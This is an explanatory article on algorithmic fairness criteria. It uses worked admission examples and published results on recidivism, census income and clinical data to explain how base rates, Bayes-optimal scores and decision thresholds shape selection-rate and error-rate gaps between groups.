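# Bayes-optimal prediction and fairness criteria: why groups can be selected at different rates when error rates barely differ

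## Base rates, Bayes-optimal prediction and the main fairness criteria

Algorithmic fairness studies how statistical predictions about people, and the decisions based on them, affect different groups. Lenders predict who will repay a loan, courts predict who will be re-arrested, and employers predict who will do well in a job. Researchers have proposed dozens of criteria for judging such systems. Most involve computing some rate separately for each group and checking whether the results match, but researchers disagree about which rate to use.

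In a hypothetical example, a training programme receives 1,000 applications from group A and 1,000 from group B. If admitted, 500 of the applicants from A and 200 from B would complete the course. A group's base rate, p, is the share of its members for whom the predicted outcome occurs, so p is 50% in A and 20% in B. With a perfect predictor, the programme admits exactly the people who would complete the course, which is 50% of A and 20% of B. An auditor who compares admission rates finds a gap of 30 percentage points, while one who compares error rates finds no gap, because every decision in both groups was correct.

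Both auditors have counted correctly. The example doesn't specify why the base rates differ, and the reason (schooling, money, childcare, earlier discrimination) may greatly affect how one judges the 30 points.

### Counting right and wrong decisions

Real predictors make mistakes, so suppose the programme uses an imperfect entrance test and admits everyone who passes. In group A, 600 people pass, of whom 480 would complete the course, and 400 fail, of whom 20 would have completed it. In group B, 200 people pass, of whom 160 would complete the course, and 800 fail, of whom 40 would have completed it. The base rates are still 50% in group A and 20% in group B.

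Every applicant now falls into one of four categories. A true positive (TP) is someone the programme admits who would complete it, and a false positive (FP) is someone it admits who would drop out. A false negative (FN) is someone it rejects who would have completed it, and a true negative (TN) is someone it rejects who would have dropped out. A confusion matrix is a table showing the number of applicants in each category.

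| | A, admitted | A, refused | B, admitted | B, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor: would complete | 500 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Perfect predictor: would drop out | 0 | 500 | 0 | 800 |
| Entrance test: would complete | 480 | 20 | 160 | 40 |
| Entrance test: would drop out | 120 | 380 | 40 | 760 |

An invented example has the luxury of a full table. A real programme never learns whether the people it turned away would have finished.

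All the usual rates come from these counts, and they differ mainly in what goes in the denominator.

| Rate | Counts | Perfect, A | Perfect, B | Test, A | Test, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / everyone | 50% | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| True-positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 100% | 100% | 96% | 80% |
| False-negative rate | FN / (TP + FN) | 0% | 0% | 4% | 20% |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 0% | 0% | 24% | 5% |
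| True-negative rate | TN / (FP + TN) | 100% | 100% | 76% | 95% |
| Positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | 100% | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Negative predictive value | TN / (TN + FN) | 100% | 100% | 95% | 95% |

The true-positive and false-negative rates describe only the people who would complete the programme, and always add up to 100%. The false-positive and true-negative rates describe only those who would drop out, and also add up to 100%. The predictive values group people by decision, and are the share of admitted applicants who would complete and the share of rejected applicants who would drop out. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018), a catalogue of the field's definitions, links these two kinds of measure to two points of view. A capable applicant wants to know her chance of getting in, which is the true-positive rate, while the programme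 wants to know what share of the people it has admitted will finish, which is the positive predictive value.

The phrase "error rate" is therefore ambiguous. The entrance test makes fewer mistakes overall in group B, with 80 per 1,000 applicants against 140 in group A. Yet among applicants who would have completed the course, those in B are five times as likely to be turned away as those in A. From here on, as in the fairness literature, "error rates" means the false-positive and false-negative rates, each calculated among people with the same outcome.

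The word "positive" can also mislead, because it doesn't imply approval. Here a positive decision is admission, which is a benefit, and the error that wrongs an applicant is the false negative. In pretrial detention, the positive outcome is usually re-arrest and the positive decision is detention, so a false positive is a person in jail who would not have been re-arrested. In lending, some papers code repayment as the positive outcome and others code default. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness and machine learning by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, calls this inversion a frequent source of confusion. A table of error rates can't be interpreted without knowing which outcome is coded as 1.

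### Scores, decisions and what "Bayes-optimal" means

In most systems, a model first gives each person a score between 0 and 1, meant as the probability of the outcome. A rule then turns the score into a yes or no, normally by comparing it with a threshold. In the entrance test, a pass amounts to a score of 0.8, since 80% of those who pass would complete, and a fail amounts to a score of 0.05. Some fairness criteria apply to the score and others to the decision, and a system can do well on one kind and badly on the other.

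The Bayes-optimal score is the true probability of the outcome given the features available. For features X and outcome Y,

r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x).

Among all scores that use only X, this one has the smallest average squared distance from the actual outcomes. The Bayes-optimal decision follows once someone puts a price on the two kinds of error. Let a false positive cost c₁ and a false negative cost c₂. Admitting a person with score s then costs (1 − s)c₁ on average, and refusing that person costs s·c₂. Admission is the cheaper choice when

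s > c₁ / (c₁ + c₂).

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 1/2 and the programme should admit everyone who passes the test. If a false positive is six times as bad as a false negative, the ratio in *Classification*'s lending example, the threshold rises to 6/7, or about 0.86. The programme should then admit nobody, because even people who pass have only a 0.8 probability of a positive outcome.

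A Bayes-optimal prediction is the best possible given certain features, so poor features still give poor predictions. Suppose the programme knows nothing about its applicants. The Bayes-optimal score is then 0.35 for all of them, since 700 of the 2,000 would complete. If the programme knows only their group, the score is 0.5 for everyone in A and 0.2 for everyone in B. With the test results, each applicant scores either 0.8 or 0.05, and with perfect foresight, either 1 or 0. All of these scores are Bayes-optimal for the information used. Mitchell and colleagues point out that one person can score above another on one set of features and below on a different set. Because the score depends on the features used, it would be a mistake to read it as a fact about the individual.

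Group membership may be one of the features. A predictor that uses it is group-aware, and one that doesn't is group-blind. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, define the optimal classifier as group-aware. In the running example, the choice makes no difference once the test results are known, but only because the invented numbers give both groups the same completion rates, 80% for people who pass the test and 5% for people who fail it.

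The true probabilities are also never known. A fitted model estimates them from a finite sample, so a gap between groups may come from the estimation or from the population itself. Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker (2025), in *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness*, separate the two by measuring gaps in the true relation between features and outcome, regardless of which model is later fitted. The gaps they measure still depend on which features are included. They also distinguish a gap in average scores from a gap in thresholded decisions. The two differ in the entrance test, where the average score is 0.5 in A and 0.2 in B, a gap of 30 points, while the admission rates are 60% and 20%, a gap of 40 points.

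A Bayes-optimal decision is not necessarily the morally right one. As Zeng and colleagues remark, the optimal classifier "does not take fairness into account". Someone chose completion as the outcome and decided how much weight to give each kind of error. A person who thinks the programme ought to serve those with the most to gain from it, rather than those most likely to finish, has no reason to defer to the Bayes-optimal decision.

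### The main criteria

D = 1 means the programme admits someone, Y = 1 means that person would complete it, S is the score and G is the group.

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B).

The perfect predictor misses demographic parity by 30 points, and the entrance test misses it by 40. The formula for parity does not include the outcome Y, and much of the argument over the criterion is about that omission. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) object first that parity allows careless selection in one of the groups. The programme could satisfy it by admitting 350 people from A who are certain to complete and 350 people from B chosen at random, of whom about 70 would complete. They also object that parity rules out the perfect predictor whenever base rates differ. Mitchell and colleagues list reasons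 for leaving Y out: the recorded outcome may be badly measured, the difference in outcomes may itself be unjust, or one decision may be better for the person whatever happens afterwards, as with release rather than detention for almost everyone.

Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues proposed in its place, requires equal selection rates among people with the same outcome:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and for y = 0.

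This requires groups to have equal true-positive rates (y = 1) and equal false-positive rates (y = 0). The perfect predictor always satisfies the criterion. The entrance test fails both requirements, with true-positive rates of 96% and 80% and false-positive rates of 24% and 5%. *FairBED* (2026), a paper on designing experiments with fairness in mind, describes the criterion as "parity in error behaviour, not parity in selection rate".

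Equal opportunity keeps only the half with y = 1:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B).

Equal opportunity requires that people who would complete have the same chance of admission in both groups. It places no condition on people who would not complete. The perfect predictor meets the criterion by admitting 100% of those who would complete in each group, while the test leaves a gap of 16 percentage points between the groups. The name suits cases where the positive decision is a benefit. For detention, the natural counterpart is equal false-positive rates. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) describes this as detaining the same share of each race group among defendants who would not have gone on to commit a violent crime.

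Calibration within groups is a condition on the score:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s, for every score s and each group g.

Calibration requires that 80% of applicants with a score of 0.8 complete, in both A and B. The entrance test meets this criterion, since 80% complete in the higher-scoring part of each group (480 of 600 in A and 160 of 200 in B) and 5% in the lower-scoring part (20 of 400 and 40 of 800). The perfect predictor, which gives only scores of 1 and 0, is also calibrated. *Classification* shows that the Bayes-optimal score is calibrated for any group that the features identify, so ordinary accurate modelling often produces calibration even when no one aims for it. Calibration can fail when the features contain no information about the group. For example, the uninformed score of 0.35 matches the completion rate for all applicants together but not the rate for either group.

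Equal positive predictive value, also called predictive parity, is the corresponding condition on decisions:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B).

Predictive parity requires that the same share of admitted people complete the programme in each group. With the perfect predictor, 100% of those admitted complete in both groups, and with the test, 80% do. Calibration does not guarantee predictive parity in general. If there are several score levels above the threshold, one group may have a larger share of its admitted members near the top. A larger share of that group's admitted members will then complete, even though each score corresponds to the same chance of completing in both groups.

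So the entrance test satisfies calibration and predictive parity but fails demographic parity and equalized odds. Theorems on incompatible criteria explain why no adjustment of these numbers would make it satisfy all four.

Textbooks sort the criteria into three families, each defined by a form of statistical independence. Independence means that the score or decision is unrelated to the group. When applied to decisions, it is called demographic parity. Separation means that the score and group are unrelated among people with the same outcome. Equalized odds is separation applied to decisions, and equal opportunity is a weaker version. Sufficiency means that the outcome and group are unrelated among people with the same score, so knowing the group doesn't improve a prediction that already uses the score. Calibration within groups implies sufficiency, and predictive parity is a weaker condition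 than sufficiency.

Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace these ideas to American educational and employment testing. By their account, Anne Cleary defined test bias in 1966, Nancy Cole proposed what is now called equal opportunity in 1973, and Petersen and Novick proposed an equivalent of equalized odds in 1976, after which the research nearly stopped. Machine-learning researchers took up similar criteria from about 2010. The debate intensified in 2016 with a public dispute over COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, still describe the debate as unresolved.

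### Differences and ratios

Two common ways to measure how badly a predictor fails a criterion are to take the difference between the groups' rates or their ratio. The perfect predictor's admission rates of 50% and 20% have a difference of 30 points and a ratio of 0.4. Zeng and colleagues use differences. For equalized odds, they take the larger of the two error-rate gaps, which for the entrance test is the 19-point gap in false-positive rates. Ratios come up in discussions of the "80 percent rule" from American discrimination law, which treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the other group's as a warning sign.

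Comparing groups by ratio instead of by difference can change the verdict. A difference stays the same size whether one counts admissions or refusals, but a ratio does not. The entrance test's true-positive rates of 80% and 96% have a ratio of 0.83, which would pass a four-fifths threshold. The corresponding false-negative rates are 20% and 4%, a ratio of five to one. The difference is 16 points in both cases. When rates are very small, however, a difference can make a large relative gap look small. Selection rates of 2% and 1% are only one point apart, though members of one group are twice as likely to be chosen.

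## How base rates enter selection rates and error rates

The entrance test admits 60% of group A and 20% of group B, a gap of 40 points, although their base rates differ by only 30 points. Part of the gap comes from the difference in base rates and the rest from the test's unequal error rates. Some short algebra separates these two parts for any predictor. For Bayes-optimal scores, a further result relates the errors to the base rates.

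### Splitting the selection gap

Everyone the programme admits either would complete the course or would drop out. People who would complete make up a share p of their group and get in at the true-positive rate (TPR). People who would drop out make up the remaining 1 − p and get in at the false-positive rate (FPR). So in any group,

selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR.

For the entrance test, this gives 0.5 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.60 in A and 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.20 in B.

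Now imagine that the test treated A's applicants exactly as it treats B's, passing 80% of those who would complete and 5% of those who would drop out. The programme would then admit 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 42.5% of A. The step from 20% to 42.5% comes from the base rates, since the error rates are the same at both ends of it. The step from 42.5% to 60% comes from the error rates. In symbols,

selection gap = (p_A − p_B)(TPR_B − FPR_B) + p_A(TPR_A − TPR_B) + (1 − p_A)(FPR_A − FPR_B).

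In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) prove the identity in this form by subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's, then adding and subtracting the imagined rate (42.5% in this case). Matsui Smola and Smola use the same identity for whole score distributions.

The base-rate term, (p_A − p_B)(TPR_B − FPR_B), is the difference in base rates multiplied by the difference in admission rates between people in B who would complete and those who would drop out. For the entrance test, it is 0.30 × 0.75, or 22.5 points. The true-positive term is the gap in true-positive rates multiplied by the share of A who would complete, or 0.5 × 16 = 8 points. The false-positive term is the gap in false-positive rates multiplied by the share of A who would drop out, or 0.5 × 19 = 9.5 points. The three terms add up to 40 points.

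The split depends slightly on the starting point. Applying A's error rates to B's applicants instead gives a base-rate term of 0.30 × 0.72 = 21.6 points, and the error rates account for the other 18.4. Neither version is more correct, and they give the same result when the two groups have equal error rates.

The identity takes the error rates as given, but they may differ because the base rates do, so the 22.5 points are not necessarily the full effect of the base rates. The entrance test, for example, is calibrated within both groups, and only the share of people who pass differs, yet the error rates are far apart.

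### Equal error rates, unequal selection rates

Suppose the programme buys a better test, with a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5% in both groups. In A, it admits 475 of the 500 people who would complete the programme and 25 of the 500 who would drop out. In B, it admits 190 of the 200 who would complete and 40 of the 800 who would drop out. The selection rates are 50% in A and 23% in B.

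Both error-rate gaps are zero, so the whole selection gap of 27 points (0.9 × 30) comes from the base-rate term. The test satisfies equalized odds, yet applicants from A are more than twice as likely to get in.

McNamara (2019), in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*, proved the general rule. Under equalized odds,

selection gap = (TPR − FPR) × base-rate gap.

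Equalized odds makes the error-rate terms in the identity zero, so the proof only requires deleting them. A predictor that beats chance but makes mistakes has a TPR − FPR strictly between 0 and 1, so under equalized odds its selection rates must be closer together than the base rates but still differ. For example, a test with a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 30% would turn the 30-point gap in base rates into a 12-point gap in selection rates.

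If two groups have different base rates but the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR), their selection rates are equal only when TPR equals FPR, which makes the test useless for predicting the outcome. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) gives the example of a bank that shortlists 30% of the mortgage applicants who would repay and 30% of those who would not. Two groups with base rates of 33% and 10% then both have a selection rate of 30%.

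The theorem also means that an auditor can sometimes detect unequal error rates from selection rates and base rates alone. Under equalized odds, the selection gap cannot exceed the base-rate gap. The original entrance test has a selection gap of 40 points and a base-rate gap of 30, so its error rates must differ between the groups.

*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion as an inequality. It studies features that have the same distribution in both groups among people with the same outcome, which guarantees equalized odds for any classifier using them. The selection gap of such a classifier is at most the base-rate gap. Zhao and colleagues present this as good news, because a developer can enforce equalized odds without making the selection gap larger than a perfect predictor's. McNamara sees this narrowing of the selection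 gap as a kind of "algorithmic affirmative action".

That label seems a stretch, because ordinary mistakes are enough to produce the shrinkage. The better test wrongly admits 40 people from B and wrongly refuses 10, so it admits 230 although only 200 would complete. In A, where half would complete, it makes 25 mistakes of each kind, so it still admits 500. Errors at equal rates move both groups' selection rates towards a common value, even if no one intends to bring them closer.

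Error rates are never exactly equal in practice, and McNamara also gives a result for approximately equal rates. If each group's TPR and FPR are within a fraction δ of the overall rates, the selection gap can differ from the exact formula by at most δ times the sum of the two groups' selection rates under exactly equal error rates. For the better test, that sum is 0.50 + 0.23 = 0.73, so with δ = 5% the gap must be between about 23 and 31 points. The tolerance is proportional, so a group's TPR can differ from an overall rate of 95% by nearly 5 points, but its FPR can differ from an overall rate of 5% by only a quarter of a point.

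### Average scores within each outcome

A Bayes-optimal score restricts the error rates, which have been unconstrained so far. A group's base rate and the explained share R² together determine the average score among people who have the outcome and among people who don't. These averages are the counterparts, for scores, of the true-positive and false-positive rates. Applying a threshold can enlarge or shrink the gaps between groups.

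The derivation uses only calibration within groups and goes in four steps.

1. *Everyone in the group.* Among people with score s, the completion rate is s, so averaging the scores over the whole group gives the group's completion rate. The average score is p.

2. *The spread of the scores.* The outcome is 1 for a share p of the group and 0 for the rest, so its variance is p(1 − p). For a calibrated score, R² is the variance of the score divided by p(1 − p). The average of the squared score is the squared mean plus the variance, or p² + R²p(1 − p).

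3. *People with the outcome.* A person with score s has the outcome with probability s, so high scores are over-represented among people who have it. Their average score is the average of s × s divided by p, which is p + (1 − p)R².

4. *People without the outcome.* A person with score s lacks the outcome with probability 1 − s. The average score in this case is the average of s(1 − s) divided by 1 − p, which is p(1 − R²).

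With the entrance test, 60% of group A score 0.8 and the rest score 0.05. The variance of these scores is 0.135, so R² = 0.135/0.25 = 0.54. The formulas give an average score of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.54 = 0.77 among people who would complete and 0.5 × 0.46 = 0.23 among people who would drop out. Counting gives the same average for the 500 who would complete, since 480 of them score 0.8 and 20 score 0.05.

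Within a group, the two averages always differ by R². Medical statisticians call this difference the coefficient of discrimination. Stern (2023), in *Alternatives to the ROC Curve AUC and C-statistic for Risk Prediction Models*, derives the formula for patients and non-patients and credits the measure to a 2009 paper by Tjur. Stern points out that the formula is the same for every shape of risk distribution. It can therefore be used to compare groups even though their scores may be spread quite differently.

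Now subtract group B from group A. Among everyone, the gap in average scores is p_A − p_B, the full base-rate gap, whatever the value of R². If R² is the same in both groups, the gap among people who would complete is

[p_A + (1 − p_A)R²] − [p_B + (1 − p_B)R²] = (1 − R²)(p_A − p_B),

and the gap among people who would drop out is also (1 − R²)(p_A − p_B). The table works this out for a very informative score and a weak one.

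| Average score | A | B | Difference | Ratio A/B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R² = 0.9: everyone | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 2.5 |
| R² = 0.9: would complete | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| R² = 0.9: would drop out | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| R² = 0.2: everyone | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 2.5 |
| R² = 0.2: would complete | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 1.67 |
| R² = 0.2: would drop out | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 2.5 |

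Among applicants who would complete, and among those who would not, the informative score differs very little between groups. The weak score still differs by most of the base-rate gap, because it stays near the group's base rate for everyone. Capable applicants from B therefore get scores that mostly reflect how other people in B do.

### Small differences and constant ratios

Among people who would drop out, the average score in A is 2.5 times the average in B in both halves of the table. The averages are p_A(1 − R²) and p_B(1 − R²), so R² cancels and their ratio is p_A/p_B. Better information shrinks the difference between the averages from 24 points to 3 without changing their ratio.

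A similar ratio appears among people who would complete, when we compare how far each group's average score falls below a perfect 1. The shortfall is 0.05 in A and 0.08 in B at R² = 0.9, and 0.40 in A and 0.64 in B at R² = 0.2, so B's shortfall is 1.6 times A's in both cases.

*On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) shows the same fact geometrically. It plots two errors for each group, with the average score among people without the outcome on one axis and the average shortfall from 1 among people with the outcome on the other. All perfectly calibrated scores for a group lie on one straight line, whose slope depends only on the base rate. In group A the two errors are equal, and in group B the shortfall is always four times the other error. As the features improve, each group moves along its own line towards zero. A score that is only slightly miscalibrated stays close to the line.

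With the R² = 0.9 predictor, dropouts in A get scores 2.5 times as high as dropouts in the other group, but the difference is only 3 points. A critic could cite the ratio and a defender the difference, and both would be accurate. The difference better shows how much the predictor's errors affect people overall, while the ratio better shows how unequally the groups share those errors. Better data will not fix the ratio, at least while R² is equal across groups and below 1.

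### A check against recidivism data

McNamara reports the averages needed to see how this works with real data. McNamara trained a logistic regression to predict whether people charged with crimes in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend, using their age, sex, race and criminal history. The model was trained on 70% of the 7,214 records that the news organisation ProPublica had compiled for its investigation of COMPAS, and tested on the rest.

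| | African-American | Everyone else | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed reoffending rate | 54.1% | 39.9% | 14.2 points |
| Average score, everyone | 55.2% | 40.7% | 14.5 points |
| Average score, reoffenders | 61.5% | 47.4% | 14.1 points |
| Average score, non-reoffenders | 47.8% | 36.2% | 11.6 points |

The average scores are about one point above the observed rates in both groups, so the model is roughly calibrated on average and the gap in scores is close to the base-rate gap. If we estimate R² from the difference in average scores between reoffenders and non-reoffenders, it is about 0.14 for African-American defendants and 0.11 for everyone else. With R² this low, the theory predicts that comparing people with the same outcome should hardly reduce the gap, and the data match this prediction.

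The model explains little of the variation in reoffending, even though its AUC was 0.72, meaning that it would rank a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender 72% of the time. An AUC of that size is compatible with a small R². Stern's approximation for several simple distributions is AUC ≈ 1/2 + 0.28 × SD/(p(1 − p)), where SD is the standard deviation of the scores and p is the base rate. At a base rate near one half, an R² of 0.125 gives an AUC of about 0.70.

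McNamara then altered the data to make race harder to infer from a person's record. As the alteration grew stronger, the gap in average scores narrowed, as did the gaps among reoffenders and among non-reoffenders, and the AUC fell somewhat. This is one dataset and one method of altering it, so the result illustrates the link between the gaps but is only a weak test of it.

### When one group is easier to predict

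The (1 − R²) formula assumes that the score explains the same share of variance in both groups. If it doesn't, the gap between the groups' average scores is different for people with the outcome and people without it. Within each group, the average scores of people with and without the outcome are R² apart, so the gap among people with the outcome minus the gap among people without it equals R_A² − R_B². The entrance test has R² = 0.54 in A and 0.5625 in B, and the gap in average score is 12 points among people who would complete and 14.25 points among people who would drop out.

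Larger differences in R² change the gaps between the groups' average scores considerably. If R² is 0.9 in A and 0.5 in B, people who would complete have an average score of 0.95 in A and 0.60 in B, a gap of 35 points, which is wider than the base-rate gap. People who would drop out average 0.05 in A and 0.10 in B, so that gap reverses. Scores in B cluster around its low base rate, which lowers the scores of people who would complete and slightly raises the scores of those who would drop out.

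If we swap the values, so that R² is 0.5 in A and 0.9 in B, people who would complete have an average score of 0.75 in A and 0.92 in B. A has the higher base rate, but its completers now score 17 points lower on average. Among people who would drop out, A's average is 23 points higher. The gap in average scores among everyone is 30 points in both versions.

Groups can also have equal base rates but unequal R². Their average scores are then equal, but strong applicants in the group that is harder to predict get lower scores than strong applicants in the other group, and weak applicants get higher ones. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) reports a real case that looks like this. The researchers used clinical notes from 25,879 patients at a Boston hospital to predict deaths in intensive care. The model's error rates for Hispanic and Black patients were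 very different, and base rates can't explain much of that difference because the two groups had similar death rates, 10.3% and 10.9%.

### What happens with learned scores

A learned score is neither exactly calibrated nor exactly Bayes-optimal. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, asked what one can still say about it. They measure the separation gap, which takes each group's average score among people with a given outcome, finds its distance from the average for everyone with that outcome, and averages these distances over the population. For the Bayes-optimal score that uses group membership, they prove that

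separation gap ≥ noise × base-rate variation.

Noise is the fraction of the outcome's total variance in the combined population that all the features together leave unexplained. Base-rate variation is the average distance between a group's base rate and the overall rate. With perfect prediction, the noise is zero and the bound is uninformative.

In the running example, the groups are the same size and the overall rate is 35%, so the base-rate variation is 0.15. When R² is 0.9 in both groups, the noise is 0.09 and the bound is 0.0135. When R² is 0.2, the noise is 0.72 and the bound is 0.108. These bounds are smaller than the 3 and 24 points in the table because they measure each group against the overall average, which lies between the groups. The bound is exact here, as it is with any two groups whenever the same group has the higher average score among people with each outcome.

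Liu and colleagues extend the bound to any score by subtracting a penalty for being worse than optimal. With squared error, the penalty is twice the square root of the excess loss. They also prove that the overall gap is at least the base-rate variation minus the same penalty.

The penalty grows so fast that, in the R² = 0.2 example, the separation bound no longer guarantees a gap once a score's average squared error is 0.003 above the lowest possible value of 0.164. At R² = 0.9, the margin is only about 0.00005. For most practical models, then, the theorem describes what training moves toward more than it guarantees a gap in the current model.

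In their experiments, they fitted logistic regressions to the Broward County data and to Adult, a standard US census dataset of 48,842 people used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. As they added training examples, the prediction loss fell but the separation gap did not. For race in the Broward data, the gap settled at about 0.05. McNamara's figures for two racial groups from the same county would give a bound of about 0.06, so the result is in the range the theory suggests.

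The income scores were also close to calibrated for each gender and race, even when the model couldn't use those attributes. This supports applying the derivation above to ordinary models, though calibration plots with ten score bands can miss small errors.

Liu and colleagues summarise their result by writing that scores violate separation more strongly as their excess loss falls. This is consistent with the finding that better prediction shrinks the gap, because excess loss compares a score with the best possible one for the same features. More training data moves a score towards that optimum, including whatever gap the optimum has, while better features change the optimum and can therefore shrink the gap.

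### More data and better features

Chen and colleagues split the gap in error rates between groups into three sources. Variance comes from having a limited training sample, and more examples reduce it. Bias comes from a model too rigid to fit the true pattern, and a more flexible model reduces it. Noise is the error that even the Bayes-optimal predictor makes, and only measuring more about each person reduces it. They prove that if noise differs between groups, a model can bring the expected gap to zero only by using additional information or by departing from the Bayes-optimal predictor and accepting more bias or variance.

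On the Adult data, their random forest missed 45% of high-earning women and 39% of high-earning men. It wrongly classed 3% of lower-earning women and 11% of lower-earning men as high earners. Growing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap in false-negative rates by 40%. But when they extrapolated the curves to unlimited data, gaps of about 4 points in false-negative rates and 8 points in false-positive rates remained. The gap in false-positive rates was already about 8 points, so on this estimate more data would barely reduce it.

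Attributing what remains to noise is harder. One estimation method put the unavoidable error at 10–19% for men and 4–7% for women, but another gave overlapping ranges. Extrapolated curves also can't separate noise from the bias of the chosen model. Some gaps come from a shortage of data. In a test on book reviews, the model's squared error was larger for female authors, and the same researchers estimated that collecting more examples from the under-represented gender could eliminate the gap.

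The effect of better features is easiest to see in the running example. The table compares Bayes-optimal scores that use progressively more information.

| What the score uses | R² in A and B | Gap, everyone | Gap, would complete | Gap, would drop out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group only | 0 and 0 | 30 points | 30 points | 30 points |
| Entrance test | 0.54 and 0.56 | 30 points | 12 points | 14 points |
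| Perfect foresight | 1 and 1 | 30 points | 0 points | 0 points |

More informative features shrink the score gaps between groups among people with the same outcome, but the overall score gap equals the base-rate gap at every level of R². An organisation that wants similar error rates therefore has a good reason to invest in better measurements, but it can't equalise selection rates this way.

The one exception is the uninformed score of 0.35 for everyone. It isn't calibrated within either group, so the formulas don't apply to it, and it produces no gap of any kind. Adding the first useful features will usually create a parity gap.

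New features also need to be informative about both groups. An additional feature can't lower R² for a Bayes-optimal score that uses group membership, since irrelevant features don't change the score, but it can raise R² in only one group. If R² is 0.5 in both groups, the gap among people who would complete is 15 points. Raising R² to 0.9 in A alone widens the gap to 35 points.

Among managers and executives in the Adult data, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men, compared with 54% and 46% in all other occupations. Chen and colleagues suggested that the available variables explain more of the variation in managers' pay for men than for women, and that dividing "managerial" into finer job categories might reduce the gap.

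## What happens when scores are turned into decisions

When R² is the same in both groups, the gap in average scores among people with the same outcome is never wider than the base-rate gap. The gap in selection rates among those people can be wider, because a threshold turns each score into a yes or a no, and people with nearly equal scores can get opposite decisions. A threshold can also give the same decision to people with very different scores.

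Suppose the programme knows only which group each applicant belongs to, so everyone in A scores 0.5 and everyone in B scores 0.2. If it admits people who score above 0.4, it takes all of A and nobody from B. The groups' average scores differ by 30 percentage points, but their admission rates, true-positive rates and false-positive rates all differ by 100. With a threshold of 0.6, the programme would admit nobody, and the gaps in all three rates would be zero.

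*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* uses data on about 15,000 American adults to estimate diabetes risk from age, body mass index and race. The average risk is 11% among Asian Americans and 9% among White Americans. If doctors screen everyone whose risk is at least 1.5%, they screen 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of White Americans. Among people who don't have diabetes, they screen 79% and 67%. The two groups' average risks differ by 2 percentage points, while their selection rates and false-positive rates each differ by 12.

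### Two bell curves

A simple model shows when a threshold widens the gaps. Suppose the entrance test gives each applicant a number x. Among people who would complete the course, x follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with variance 1, centred at d/2. Among people who would drop out, the curve is the same but centred at −d/2. Both curves are the same in groups A and B, so the test separates people who would complete the course from those who would drop out equally well in each group. The distance d between the centres measures how informative the test is. The base rates are again 50% and 20%, and the two kinds of error are equally bad, so the programme should admit anyone whose probability of completing is above 1/2.

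In *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination*, Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2017) use this model, with the curves centred at 0 and d, to describe how likely pedestrians stopped by the police are to be carrying a weapon. They chose it mainly because it makes the calculations fast.

The best cut-off for a programme that knows each applicant's group takes three steps to derive.

1. *The evidence in a test result.* At any x, the height of the completers' curve divided by the height of the dropouts' curve is exp(−(x − d/2)²/2) / exp(−(x + d/2)²/2). The squared terms cancel, which leaves e^(dx).

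2. *The base rate.* Before the test, the odds that a member of the group would complete are p/(1 − p). Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by the evidence, so the odds after the test are e^(dx) × p/(1 − p).

3. *The decision.* A probability above 1/2 means odds above 1. The programme should therefore admit an applicant when

x > ln((1 − p)/p) / d.

In group A the odds before the test are even, so the cut-off is 0 for any d. In group B the odds are four to one against, so the cut-off is ln 4 / d, or about 1.39/d. The table compares a strong signal with a weak one, with gaps calculated from unrounded rates.

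| | d = 4: A | d = 4: B | Gap | d = 1: A | d = 1: B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | 0 | 0.35 | | 0 | 1.39 | |
| Selection rate | 50.0% | 19.8% | 30.2 points | 50.0% | 6.1% | 43.9 points |
| True-positive rate | 97.7% | 95.1% | 2.6 points | 69.1% | 18.8% | 50.4 points |
| False-positive rate | 2.3% | 0.9% | 1.3 points | 30.9% | 3.0% | 27.9 points |
| All errors | 2.3% | 1.7% | 0.5 points | 30.9% | 18.6% | 12.2 points |

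With the strong signal, the programme admits people from A two and a half times as often as people from B, yet the two groups' error rates differ by less than 3 percentage points. With the weak signal, every gap is large. A capable applicant has a 69% chance of admission in A and 19% in B, although the test identifies capable applicants equally well in both groups.

When the signal is weak, applying the threshold widens the gaps between the groups. Their average scores differ by 30 points among everyone, 28 among people who would complete and 23 among people who would drop out, while their selection rates differ by 44, 50 and 28 points respectively. With the strong signal, the threshold barely changes the overall gap and slightly narrows the other two, which were only about 3 and 2 points before.

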